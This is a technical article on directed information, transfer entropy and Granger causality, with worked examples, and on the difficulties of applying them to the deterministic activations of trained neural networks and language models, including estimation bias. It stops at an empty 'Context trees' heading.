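# Directed information as a measure of causal influence inside neural networks, and the problem of deterministic activations

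## What does directed information measure?

Directed information is a quantity from information theory. Given two sequences that unfold together in time, it measures, in bits, how much the past and present of the first help predict the present value of the second, beyond what the second's own past provides. The information theorist James Massey gave the quantity its current form in 1990 while working on communication channels. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) surveys its later uses, including gambling, data compression, control engineering and gene networks. Neuroscientists apply it to recordings of neural activity to infer which neurons influence which.

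The same method could be applied to artificial neural networks. Anyone who runs a trained network can record the output of every internal part, far more completely than a neuroscientist can record a brain, and may well want to know which parts most influence which others. Ranking influence from these recordings alone would take little effort. But directed information measures reductions in uncertainty, and in a trained network the input and learned weights usually fix every internal value exactly, whereas brain tissue is noisy.

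### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a random variable X is the uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all values x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of x. The result is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs per independent draw of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because most flips come out as expected. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y once X is known.

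Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It has no direction, because exchanging X and Y leaves it unchanged. A thermometer reading provides as many bits about the temperature as the temperature provides about the reading, even though the temperature causes the reading and not the reverse.

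*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) explains why two simple ways to give mutual information a direction are not enough. The first is to compare H(X|Y) with H(Y|X). Their difference always equals H(X) − H(Y), so the comparison only shows which variable is more uncertain to begin with. The second is to add a time lag and measure how much information X now shares with Y a moment later. This helps somewhat, but it can still give a misleading result. Schreiber simulated a chain of 100 sites in which each site's next value depended on its own current value and that of its upstream neighbour, so influence could run in only one direction. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a regular alternation. The lagged mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit, even though no site was sending its neighbour new information, because each site's next state already followed from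 its own history.

The remedy is to discount that history first, and conditional mutual information does so. It is the information that two variables share once a third, Z, is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditioning on Z can lower the mutual information between X and Y, as it does when Z accounts for everything they have in common. It can also raise it, for example when X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match. X alone provides no information about Y, so I(X;Y) is 0, but X determines Y once Z is known, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit.

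Conditioning does not supply a direction either. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, point out that the conditional mutual information of X and Y given Z is zero whether a chain runs from X through Z to Y or from Y through Z to X. Directed information gets its asymmetry from the order of events in time.

### Massey's definition

Write X^i for the first i values of the sequence X, and Y_i for the single value of Y at step i. Massey's definition for two sequences of length n is

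I(X^n → Y^n) = Σ I(X^i ; Y_i | Y^(i−1)), summed over i = 1, …, n

The first term is I(X_1; Y_1), the information that the first value of X provides about the first value of Y. The second is the information that the first two values of X provide about Y_2 when Y_1 is already known. The 100th term compares two predictions of Y_100, one based on the 99 earlier values of Y and the other based on those values and the first 100 values of X. The term is the average number of bits by which including X reduces the uncertainty about Y_100. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if X doesn't improve the prediction at any step.

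Hans Marko, a German professor of communication, had arrived at nearly the same quantity in the 1960s. He wanted a theory of dialogue, in which two parties each produce a sequence of signals and react to each other. His "directed transinformation" is the information that one party's past signals provide about the other's next signal, given the other's own past, in the limit of a long history. According to Tsur and colleagues, he applied it to the recorded actions of two monkeys and described a "dictator" pattern, in which one monkey behaved less predictably than the other and transmitted more information to it than it received.

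Massey was working on a narrower problem, the capacity of channels with feedback. A channel is a noisy link with an input X and an output Y, and its capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably. It has feedback if the sender can see earlier outputs and use them to adjust later inputs. The mutual information between the whole input and the whole output is then the wrong measure, because it also includes the sender's reactions to the output. Massey showed that the largest achievable directed information per step is an upper bound on the capacity of such a channel. He described his definition as a slight modification of Marko's. In his notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi identifies two changes. Massey sums over a finite stretch of time where Marko takes a limit, and Massey includes the present value X_i where Marko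 stops at X_(i−1).

Gerhard Kramer later rewrote the definition as a difference of two entropies, which makes the comparison with mutual information easy:

I(X^n → Y^n) = H(Y^n) − H(Y^n || X^n)

The double bar stands for causal conditioning. H(Y^n || X^n) is the sum over i of H(Y_i | Y^(i−1), X^i), so each term conditions on X only up to step i. Ordinary conditioning, written with a single bar, uses the whole of X at every step, including values that have not yet occurred. Conditioning on more values cannot increase entropy, so H(Y^n || X^n) is at least as large as H(Y^n | X^n), and directed information cannot exceed mutual information.

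Directed information is a sum of one term per time step, so it usually grows with the length of the recording. The rate, which is the limit of I(X^n → Y^n)/n as n grows, is more convenient for comparisons. If the two sequences are jointly stationary, meaning that their joint statistics do not change over time, this limit exists and equals the limit of the individual terms.

### A noisy copy

Let X be a sequence of fair coin flips, and let Y repeat the previous flip of X, with a probability of 0.1 of getting it wrong. Someone who knows only the past of Y can do no better than guess the next value: Y by itself looks like another run of fair coin flips, with an entropy of 1 bit per step. Someone who also knows X can look up the flip that Y is about to copy. The only remaining doubt is whether the copy will be faulty, and that doubt amounts to

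H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

where H(0.1) is shorthand for the entropy of a two-way event with probability 0.1. The rate from X to Y is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per step. In the other direction it is zero, since each flip of X is fresh and no record of Y, however long, helps to predict it.

The rate falls as the copy becomes less reliable. It is 1 bit with no errors, 0.189 bits with an error probability of 0.25, and zero at 0.5, where Y is independent of X. The rate is finite even with no errors, when Y is an exact function of X, because a binary sequence cannot carry more than 1 bit per step.

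Amblard and Michel report a result on hypothesis testing that gives these numbers a practical meaning. Suppose an observer must decide from a recording whether X influences Y, and requires a low probability of missing a real influence. The smallest achievable probability of a false alarm then shrinks exponentially with the length of the recording, and the exponent is the directed information. For the noisy copy, this probability halves about every two steps.

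### The conservation law

Massey also found that mutual information splits exactly into a forward and a backward part:

I(X^n ; Y^n) = I(X^n → Y^n) + I(Y^(n−1) → X^n)

The backward part is the sum over i of I(Y^(i−1) ; X_i | X^(i−1)), which measures how much earlier values of Y help predict X. In *A few notes on directed information*, the blogger kosti interprets it as the strength of the feedback from past outputs to future inputs.

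To prove this, we build up the joint probability of the two sequences step by step, drawing each X_i from the past of both and then each Y_i from the past of both together with X_i. The joint probability is therefore a product of two factors, one for X causally conditioned on the earlier values of Y and one for Y causally conditioned on X. We divide the first factor by the marginal probability of the X sequence and the second by that of the Y sequence, then take logarithms and average. The first ratio gives the backward term, the second gives the forward term, and their sum is the mutual information.

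In the noisy copy the backward part is zero, so directed and mutual information both equal 0.531 × (n−1) bits over n steps. The factor is n−1 because the first value of Y has no earlier flip to copy. Tsur and colleagues work out the opposite extreme, where X is a sequence of fair coin flips and Y_i = X_(i+1), so that Y always runs one step ahead. The mutual information is n−1 bits, all of it in the backward part, and the forward part is zero. An equivalent case is a channel that emits pure noise and a sender who repeats the last output as the next input. The channel transmits nothing, yet its input and output share almost a bit per step. The equation Y_i = X_(i+1) defines Y in terms of X, but the information runs from Y to X. Directed information depends only on the joint probabilities and the order in time, not on how the system is written down.

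The split is slightly lopsided. If X_i and Y_i depend on each other within the same step, in a way that neither past explains, Massey's law assigns this shared part to the forward direction. Reversing the roles of the two sequences would assign it to the other one. A more even version has three parts, namely the influence of the past of X on Y, the influence of the past of Y on X, and a same-step term that belongs to neither:

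same-step term = Σ I(X_i ; Y_i | X^(i−1), Y^(i−1))

The sum I(X^n → Y^n) + I(Y^n → X^n) counts the instantaneous dependence between X and Y twice, so it need not equal the mutual information. This instantaneous term has no direction, and it can be large when recordings are coarse in time compared with the speed of the system.

### Transfer entropy and Granger causality

Much of the applied literature uses a close relative, transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in the paper with the chain of 100 sites. In words, it is

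T(X → Y) = I( last k values of X ; Y_i | last l values of Y )

where "last" means before step i. It differs from a term of directed information in two ways: the windows k and l are finite, and the present value X_i is missing. The exact relation between a directed information term and a transfer entropy with unlimited windows is

I(X^i ; Y_i | Y^(i−1)) = I(X^(i−1) ; Y_i | Y^(i−1)) + I(X_i ; Y_i | X^(i−1), Y^(i−1))

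The first term on the right is the transfer entropy, and the second is the same-step term. Transfer entropy refers to a single step, while directed information is a sum over steps, so the right comparison is with the directed information rate. The two agree if there is no same-step dependence and the windows are long enough to contain everything relevant. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) uses a separate transfer entropy for each window length and a transfer entropy rate for the limit as the windows grow.

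Windows that are too short can make the transfer entropy lower or higher than the directed information rate. If Y copies the flip from two steps back and k is 1, the transfer entropy is zero, although the directed information rate is still 0.531 bits. The transfer entropy is too high when k = l = 1, Y repeats its own value from two steps earlier with error probability 0.1, and X echoes the last value of Y. The directed information rate from X to Y is then zero, because X adds nothing to the full past of Y. But the one-step window on Y excludes the value from two steps earlier, which X supplies, so the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits.

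Granger causality is older than both. Norbert Wiener proposed in 1956 that one signal causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other, and the economist Clive Granger turned this into a statistical test. In the usual form of the test, the analyst fits two linear regressions for Y, one on Y's own past and one on the past of both sequences, and compares the variances of the prediction errors. Linear predictors can miss nonlinear dependence. Amblard and Michel give the example of a variable whose next value depends on the square of another, symmetric random variable. The correlation between them is zero, so a linear test does not detect the dependence. They also give a more general definition without regressions, under which X does not Granger-cause Y if Y's present value is independent of X's past, given Y's own past and that of any other recorded sequences. Under this definition,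 Granger causality is absent exactly when the transfer entropy is zero, provided the transfer entropy has unlimited windows and takes the same other sequences into account.

For Gaussian variables, whose joint distribution is a multidimensional bell curve, the connection is exact in size as well. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the standard Granger measure, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, is exactly twice the transfer entropy when both use natural logarithms. In bits, as Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, write it, the relation is

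T(X → Y) = ½ log₂ ( error variance without X's past / error variance with X's past )

If knowing X halves the variance of the prediction error, the transfer entropy is half a bit. The directed information rate is also half a bit if there is no same-step dependence and the windows are long enough. Cattafesta and colleagues describe all these measures as capturing a source's unique predictive contribution, meaning the part that the variables already in the prediction do not supply.

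### Taking a third sequence into account

Two sequences are rarely alone. Schreiber analysed the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea and found more transfer from heart to breath than the other way round, but he added that both could be responding to some common trigger. If the analyst has also recorded the suspected third sequence, Z, the definition extends to include it:

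I(X^n → Y^n || Z^n) = Σ I(X^i ; Y_i | Y^(i−1), Z^i)

In the literature, this is called causally conditioned directed information. Below, "conditioned value" refers to this quantity, and "pairwise value" refers to the version that involves only X and Y. The conditioning includes Z only up to the current step because later values of Z might contain copies of Y_i. If a predictor had access to those copies, X could not improve its prediction.

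A relay shows the difference between the pairwise and conditioned values. Let Z be a noisy copy of X, one step behind and with error probability 0.1, and let Y be a copy of Z with the same delay and error probability. The combined error probability over the two links is 0.18, so the pairwise rate from X to Y is 1 − H(0.18) = 0.320 bits. The rate conditioned on Z is zero, because X adds no information about Y once Z is known. Both values are correct, but the pairwise value includes influence that travels through intermediaries, while the conditioned value leaves out whatever passes through Z. Conditioning can also raise the value. If X and Z are instead independent fair coin flips, and each Y_i records whether their previous flips matched, the pairwise rates from X to Y and from Z to Y are both zero, but each rate is 1 bit when conditioned on the other coin.

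A chain rule relates the pairwise and conditioned values. The information that X and Z jointly provide about Y equals the pairwise value from Z plus the conditioned value from X given Z, or equivalently the pairwise value from X plus the conditioned value from Z given X. In the relay, the total is 0.531 bits per step. Counting Z first assigns all of it to Z, while counting X first assigns 0.320 bits to X and 0.211 to Z. The shares depend on the order, which makes it hard to rank sources by their share.

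Writers on the subject often call directed information and transfer entropy "model-free". Barnett and colleagues say "model agnostic" and warn that applying transfer entropy to data may be very hard. These terms mean that no functional form is assumed for the link between X and Y, which may be linear, quadratic or anything else. Other assumptions are still needed. The rate is defined only if a limit exists, which is usually guaranteed by assuming stationarity. The analyst has to choose the time step, which determines what counts as the past and what counts as the same step. The conditioned value depends on which sequences are recorded, and including another can change it. Estimating any of these quantities from a finite recording requires further assumptions.

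### Parts of a network

An artificial neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to later layers. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also contain attention heads. For each token, an attention head calculates how relevant the other available tokens are and passes on a mixture of the information stored at their positions, weighted by relevance. Some networks also have expert modules, which are blocks of neurons that run only for some inputs. A component is any of these parts, from a single neuron to a whole layer, whose output can be recorded. Its activation is its output for a given input, either a number or a list of numbers.

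Tsur and colleagues mention a recent proposal to apply directed information to large language models, partly to measure how strongly the context influences the generated tokens. For influence between components inside the network, researchers can use a more direct method, intervention. They set a component's activation to a chosen value, remove it, or replace it with the activation from another input, and then observe what changes downstream. Judea Pearl's theory of causation formalizes this idea. Barnett and colleagues hold that only such perturbation can unambiguously identify a system's physical causal structure, whereas directed information is based on observing the system undisturbed.

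## How can a network's activations be treated as random sequences?

To calculate directed information from a table of recorded activations, an analyst has to decide which numbers count as earlier and which as later, and what makes them random. In a brain recording, the order comes from clock time and the randomness from noise in the tissue. A trained network has no default source of either. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) notes that transformers "permit multiple temporal interpretations", so it had to pick one. A network's activations can be ordered by depth within a single pass, token position, time step in a recurrent network, or training step.

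### Depth within a single pass

The most obvious order is the one in which the network does its calculations. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and in it layer 3 always comes before layer 7. Let A be a neuron in layer 3 and B a neuron in layer 7, and let the step i be the layer number. The sequence X then has a single real entry, X_3 = A, and Y has a single real entry, Y_7 = B. All the other entries are blanks, which are the same on every pass and carry no information. Each term of Massey's sum is I(X^i ; Y_i | Y^(i−1)). For every i other than 7, Y_i is a blank and the term is zero. At i = 7 the past of Y consists of six blanks, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and X^7 consists of A and six blanks. What remains is

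I(X^n → Y^n) = I(A ; B)

In the other direction, only the term for X_3 could be positive, but the first three entries of Y are all blank, so the total is zero.

Directed information improves on mutual information by discounting the target's own past. A component that fires only once has no past, so directed information reduces to ordinary mutual information. The forward and backward values still differ, but only because the analyst numbered the layers, in an order already known from the wiring diagram. An analyst who mistakenly put B before A would get the same number of bits from B to A. Only the strength of the link therefore remains to be measured, and I(A;B) is a symmetric measure of it. It can be positive even if A has no effect on B, for instance because both respond to the brightness of an image.

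Two neurons A and B in the same layer share a step, so Massey's definition gives a directed information of I(A;B) in both directions, even though no wire connects them. Transfer entropy is zero because it leaves out the present value of the source. When conditioned on C, the other components that feed B, directed information likewise reduces to the conditional mutual information I(A;B|C).

Depth provides a history if the analyst follows one quantity through many layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and passes the sum to the next layer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define a layer's contribution as the vector after the layer minus the vector before it. A single coordinate of the stream has a value after every layer, and these values form a sequence. But that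 sequence describes the stream, not any one component, and there is no reason to expect the same statistics at each step because each layer has its own weights.

### Token positions

An attention head's outputs across a text form a better kind of sequence. When a language model processes a text of 1,000 tokens, every attention head produces 1,000 outputs, one per position, using the same weights each time. In models that generate text, a component's output at position t can depend only on the tokens up to t, so the order is built into the calculation. At position 500, a head has 499 earlier outputs, so conditioning on the past now makes a difference.

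Layer order still matters within each position. If A is in an earlier layer than B, the output of A at position t can reach B at the same position, and so within the same step. Massey's definition of directed information counts this route, but transfer entropy does not. That is a serious omission in a transformer, where much of the information passed between layers stays at one position. When measuring directed information from B to A, the analyst should leave out the present value of B, because B at position t is computed after A at position t. Massey's conservation law splits the total mutual information in the same way, and the order of the layers justifies that split here.

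Whether B can affect A also depends on whether the model is processing a finished text or generating one. With a finished text, information moves only upward through the layers and forward through the positions, so B cannot affect A. During generation, it can. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, a sampling procedure draws one, and this token becomes the input at the next position, where every component depends on it, including those in the first layer. Anything B passes back to A must go through that token, which can carry at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

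This is feedback in Massey's sense, but a positive backward value is not evidence of it. The value can be positive even with a finished text, because B's output at one position may summarize the preceding words in a way that helps predict the next word, and A's next activation depends on that word.

Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, makes this loop the basis of a theory of language models. Bo Bai, an information theorist at Huawei, describes a model as a communication channel with memory and feedback. He writes S_1, …, S_n for the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens and U_i for the vector that the model turns into the i-th token. The directed information from the prompt to the response is then

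Σ I(S^n ; U_i | U_(n+1), …, U_(i−1)), summed over i = n+1, …, N

Each term is the information that the whole prompt provides about the next piece of the response, given the response so far. The prompt is complete before the response begins, and nothing feeds back into it. So here too, by the chain rule, the sum equals the ordinary mutual information between prompt and response.

Bai defines several other quantities based on this one. His directed rate-distortion function, for the first stage of training, is the smallest directed information per position that keeps the model's predictions within a set distance of human continuations. If the model matches human writers exactly, the function equals the directed information per position in human writing. For the later stage of training on human preferences, his rate-reward function is the smallest directed information that achieves a required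 average reward. Bai also measures single responses by taking, for each token, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the prompt to its probability without it. He proves that the running total of these logarithms never falls in expectation.

Bai's theory covers only tokens and the vectors that represent them. He deliberately keeps it independent of architecture, so it doesn't include attention heads or neurons as sources or targets. Researchers could use his measure to study how strongly a prompt constrains a response, but not which component transmits the constraint.

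### Recurrent steps and training steps

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and takes its own previous activations as part of its next input. Each neuron has an activation at every step, as in a neural recording. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) represent such systems as a "time-unrolled" graph, with a copy of each node for every time step and edges from the copies at one step to the copies at the next. An edge from a node to its own next copy represents its memory. They developed the scheme for brains but state that it also covers artificial networks. In a recurrent network, a neuron's past is its earlier copies, so Massey's definition applies without adjustment.

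Several researchers have used training steps as the time axis. In *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021) logged the outputs of neurons during training, one value per training example. They thresholded each output to 0 or 1 and used windows of one step to estimate the transfer entropy between neurons in adjacent layers. They then scaled the weight updates by the result.

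The training examples came in shuffled order, which makes the result hard to interpret. A neuron's "past" is its response to the previous example, which is unrelated to the current one. If the weights were fixed and the examples were drawn independently, the exact transfer entropy would be zero for every pair of neurons, however strongly connected, because responses to one image don't help predict responses to the next. Any nonzero value must come from the changing weights, from shuffling a finite set of examples, or from estimation error in short series. Directed information includes the present value of the source, so in this setting it would instead equal I(A;B) per example, as in the single-pass case. Tsur and colleagues mention the same reduction for a gambler whose races and side information are independent from day to day.

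An earlier study of image-processing networks, *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks* (2017), explains its measure with the question "Have these nodes responded to similar inputs in a similar way before?" This question concerns similar behaviour, which two neurons can show without either influencing the other.

Sequences of this kind also drift as the network learns. *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024) uses a moving threshold because the average activations change considerably during training. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) takes one value per sweep of training to study grokking, the sudden late improvement of some models on new data. The drift is the object of interest there, but it is of little use for ranking influence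 inside a finished network, because the weights no longer change.

### Where the randomness comes from

A deterministic activation has only one possible value once the input and weights are given, so its entropy is then zero. But its value varies across inputs, so it is a random variable if the analyst draws the inputs at random.

Suppose a network receives pictures of a cat, a dog, a fox or a car. Neuron A is active for the cat and the dog, and neuron B is active for the cat, the dog and the fox. If all four pictures are equally common, B has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and knowing A reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, so I(A;B) is 0.311 bits. If only the cat and the car appear, equally often, A and B always agree and I(A;B) is 1 bit. If only the dog and the fox appear, B is always active and I(A;B) is zero. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a ranking based on the spread of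 inputs depends on the set of inputs as well as the network, and could change with another set. Continuous activations add a further difficulty because the exact value of I(A;B) can be infinite.

Token sampling is another source of randomness. Even with a fixed prompt, a language model can write many different responses, and its activations differ among them. But all the randomness comes from the choice of tokens, which affects every component, and no head has noise of its own. Two heads may therefore vary together only because both respond to the same sampled token.

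Dropout gives each neuron separate noise by switching off a random selection of neurons on every pass, so the same input produces different activations each time. Developers normally use it only during training, to keep the network from relying too much on any one neuron. An analyst could leave it on afterwards, or add random numbers to every activation, but would then be studying an altered network, and the amount of noise would affect the measured directed information.

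Small numerical differences between runs could be a source of noise. Computers round each sum, so the order in which they add a list of numbers can slightly change the total. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested language models in 12 configurations that differed in the type and number of processors and in batch size, the number of requests processed together. The models always chose the most probable token, which in principle makes their output deterministic. Yet for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was about 9 percentage points with one common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports similar variation in token probabilities on both NVIDIA and Huawei processors.

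Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel threads do their additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes the part about threads. A typical language model's forward pass gives identical results whenever the whole batch is identical, but a server groups requests into batches whose size depends on its load, and batch size affects the order of addition. The lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 were identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026)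 also considers the explanation based on threads and rounding incomplete, and the experiment supports that view. The data of Yuan and colleagues fit that view too, since they varied batch size among other things.

Numerical noise is a poor basis for measuring influence because it depends on the server as much as on the network, and it disappears when the analyst controls the batch. The differences it causes are tiny until one changes which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, after which all later activations differ. Because of this noise, an analyst who replays a text to record more components may not get exactly the same activations.

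### Stationarity and repetition

Probabilities have to be estimated from repeated observations. Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*, describe two ways to collect them. An analyst can pool the values along one long recording, which is valid only if the process is stationary, or repeat the experiment many times and pool the values from the same moment in each repetition. The second method does not require stationarity, and it also shows how information transfer changes over time. It is much easier to apply to a trained network than in neuroscience, because each repetition is another run of a program rather than another trial with a human or animal subject.

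| Order | Does the target have a past? | Is the sequence stationary? | What is a repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in one pass | No, if each component fires once | No, each layer has its own weights | Another input |
| Token position | Yes | Not in general | Another text, or another response to the same prompt |
| Recurrent time step | Yes | Only with a stationary input, after the start-up phase | Another input sequence |
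| Training step | Yes, the response to earlier examples | No, the weights change | Another training run |

There is direct evidence that activations are not stationary across token positions. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of two language models on samples from a large text collection and compared them with an artificial signal that was stationary by construction. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant for the artificial signal. The correlation between an activation and earlier ones depended on position as well as on the distance between them. The activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at a given token.

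Pooling all positions can therefore be misleading. If two unrelated activations both grow over the course of a text, their large values both tend to occur late, so the two look dependent. Conditioning on the target's past removes some of this effect, but not necessarily all. A single text, such as a recipe, also stays in one genre, so even a very long recording covers only a small part of what the model can do. Pooling over many texts at a fixed position avoids both problems, but it gives a separate value for each position. According to Tsur and colleagues, most estimators target a single rate and assume a stationary process in which one long recording is representative.

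### Reducing a vector to one number

A neuron outputs one number per step, but an attention head outputs a vector that often has a hundred or more entries, and a layer outputs one that can have thousands. Estimating probabilities in so many dimensions takes enormous amounts of data, so researchers usually reduce each vector to a single number first.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues record the norm, or length, of each head's output vector over 100 generated tokens. Zhang and colleagues do the same, then standardise each sequence to a mean of zero and a variance of one to remove its overall scale and keep only its pattern over time. The norm measures how strongly a head responds but not in which direction. Suppose a head outputs (3, 4) for a singular subject and (−3, −4) for a plural one, each half of the time, and a later component depends on the difference. The vector provides 1 bit of information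 about the later component, but the norm provides none because it is 5 in both cases. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification that works for large-scale patterns but cannot capture everything a head encodes.

A projection keeps only the vector's component along one fixed direction, such as the one that best separates singular from plural subjects. In the example above, this would recover the full bit. However, the analyst has to choose the direction beforehand, and a head that matters for some other reason will appear inactive.

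The directions can be found automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The strength of one item at each token forms a sequence. Lubana and colleagues show that the standard training objective implicitly treats these strengths as independent across tokens, which conflicts with the strong dependence they found in the activations. Their alternative splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the context and a part that can't. This resembles directed information, which also excludes what the past already explains, but the context here is the whole earlier representation rather than the past of one component.

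In a single pass, any such reduction can only lower the mutual information or leave it unchanged, because processing a variable cannot add information about another. With sequences, reduction can also increase the directed information. Suppose the target outputs two numbers at each step, a fresh coin flip and the flip from the step before, and the source repeats the target's previous flip. The source adds nothing to the target's full past, so the directed information is zero. An analyst who keeps only the second of the target's numbers will find 1 bit per step, because the discarded number made the source redundant. Wollstadt and colleagues give a similar example of missing information, a pendulum whose position at its lowest point does not show whether it is still, swinging left or swinging right. One earlier position resolves this for the pendulum, but in the coin-flip example no number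 of earlier values of the kept number would help.

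## How is directed information estimated from data?

To calculate directed information, an analyst needs the probability of each value of Y after a particular history, and must estimate it from counts in a recording. Estimating it directly would require many occurrences of that history, but a history of 100 values almost never occurs twice. Every estimator therefore needs a rule for treating different histories as alike, and the methods differ mainly in that rule.

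### Counting

The simplest rule is to ignore everything but the last few values. The analyst chooses a memory length k and, at each step, notes the present values of X and Y together with their last k values. The share of steps with a given combination then replaces its probability in

I( present and last k values of X ; Y_i | last k values of Y )

The plug-in estimator works only for sequences whose elements take a finite number of values, so the analyst must first sort continuous activations into bins.

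Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou (2015), in *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality*, proved how fast the estimate approaches the true value. They assume that the next step of the two sequences depends on at most the last k steps of both, and that Y on its own also has a memory of at most k steps. If the true value is positive, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps. For the noisy copy with error probability 0.1, whose true rate is 0.531 bits, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.95/√n bits, or about 0.03 bits after 1,000 steps and 0.01 bits after 10,000.

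The table can easily become too large for the data to fill. If X has a possible values and Y has b, the table needs (ab)^(k+1) cells, one for each combination. For two binary sequences, that is 16 cells when k is 1, 4,096 when k is 5, and about 4 million when k is 10. With eight bins for each sequence, it is 4,096 cells when k is 1 and 69 billion when k is 5. When most combinations occur rarely or never, the estimate comes out too high, because a history that occurs once is followed by only one value of Y, and X therefore seems to predict Y perfectly there.

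### When the true value is zero

Even for two unrelated sequences, the plug-in estimate is almost always above zero. Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou worked out its distribution in this case. For large n, the estimate in bits multiplied by 2n ln 2 follows a chi-square distribution, the standard reference distribution for tests on tables of counts, with

b^k (a^(k+1) − 1)(b − 1)

degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so this result also gives the size of the false reading. Two unrelated binary sequences with k = 5 have 2,016 degrees of freedom. The average estimate is then about 0.015 bits after 100,000 steps, and more than 0.14 bits after 10,000.

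The same result provides a significance test. The null hypothesis is that X has no predictive influence on Y, so the true directed information is zero. With binary sequences and k = 1, the test has 6 degrees of freedom, and chance alone produces a chi-square value above 12.6 only 5% of the time. After 1,000 steps, an estimate above 0.009 bits is significant at the 5% level. After 100,000 steps, the threshold falls to 0.00009 bits, so an estimate can be statistically significant but far too small to matter.

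Most other estimators have no such formula, so analysts create the null case by shuffling the data. In *NetDI*, Yellapantula, Forseth and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings from electrodes on the brains of seven epilepsy patients. They scrambled the time order of the source signal in every trial and estimated the directed information again. They repeated this several times and subtracted the average from the original estimate to correct its bias. But scrambling also destroys the source's dependence on its own past, so the shuffled data differ from the real data in more than the loss of the link between source and target. Pairing the source from one trial with the target from another would avoid this. In a language model, the analyst could pair one head's activations on one text with another head's activations on a different text.

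### The target's own memory

The assumption that Y alone has a short memory usually fails. Schamberg and Coleman (2018), in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, showed that X and Y can jointly have a short memory while Y on its own has an unlimited one. This normally happens when X influences Y and X also has a memory of its own. The exceptions are sources whose values don't depend on one another and that each affect the target at a single delay, plus a set of finely balanced cases that has probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random.

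The noisy copy shows why if we give its source memory. Let X keep its last value with probability 0.9 and switch with probability 0.1, while Y still copies the previous value of X with error probability 0.1. If X is known, only its previous value is needed to predict Y. Otherwise that value has to be guessed from the past of Y, and every earlier value of Y helps a little. The true rate is about 0.298 bits. With k = 1, the analyst uses only the last value of Y, which makes Y look less predictable from its own past than it is, and attributes the difference to X. The estimate then settles at 0.333 bits, and a longer recording won't improve it.

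A longer window reduces this error but needs a larger table. In the example, the value falls to 0.306 bits with k = 2 and to 0.299 with k = 3. *Universal Estimation of Directed Information* (Jiao, Permuter and colleagues, 2012) notes that, under mild conditions, this kind of error shrinks exponentially with the window length. The problem is worst when the memory fades slowly.

Schamberg and Coleman bound the true value from above and below instead of estimating it. The windowed value is an upper bound, provided the window covers the joint memory. For a lower bound, they give the weaker of the two predictions a "stale" history of X, which stops some steps before the present. The improvement from adding the recent values of X is then at most the true directed information. In the sticky example, leaving out the last two relevant values of X gives a lower bound of 0.282 bits, so the true rate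 lies between 0.282 and 0.306 bits. They also simulated two three-valued sequences that influence each other. After 50,000 steps, the ordinary estimate had converged on a wrong value, while the error of the stale-history estimate was still falling.

The bias affects estimates of an influence's size more than tests of whether it exists. If X has no influence, the target alone does have a short memory, as Schamberg and Coleman also prove, and the windowed value is correctly zero. This requires that the window covers the joint memory and that every combination of values can occur. A significance test can therefore be sound even when the estimated number of bits is wrong, but ranking influences by size requires accurate estimates.

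### Context trees

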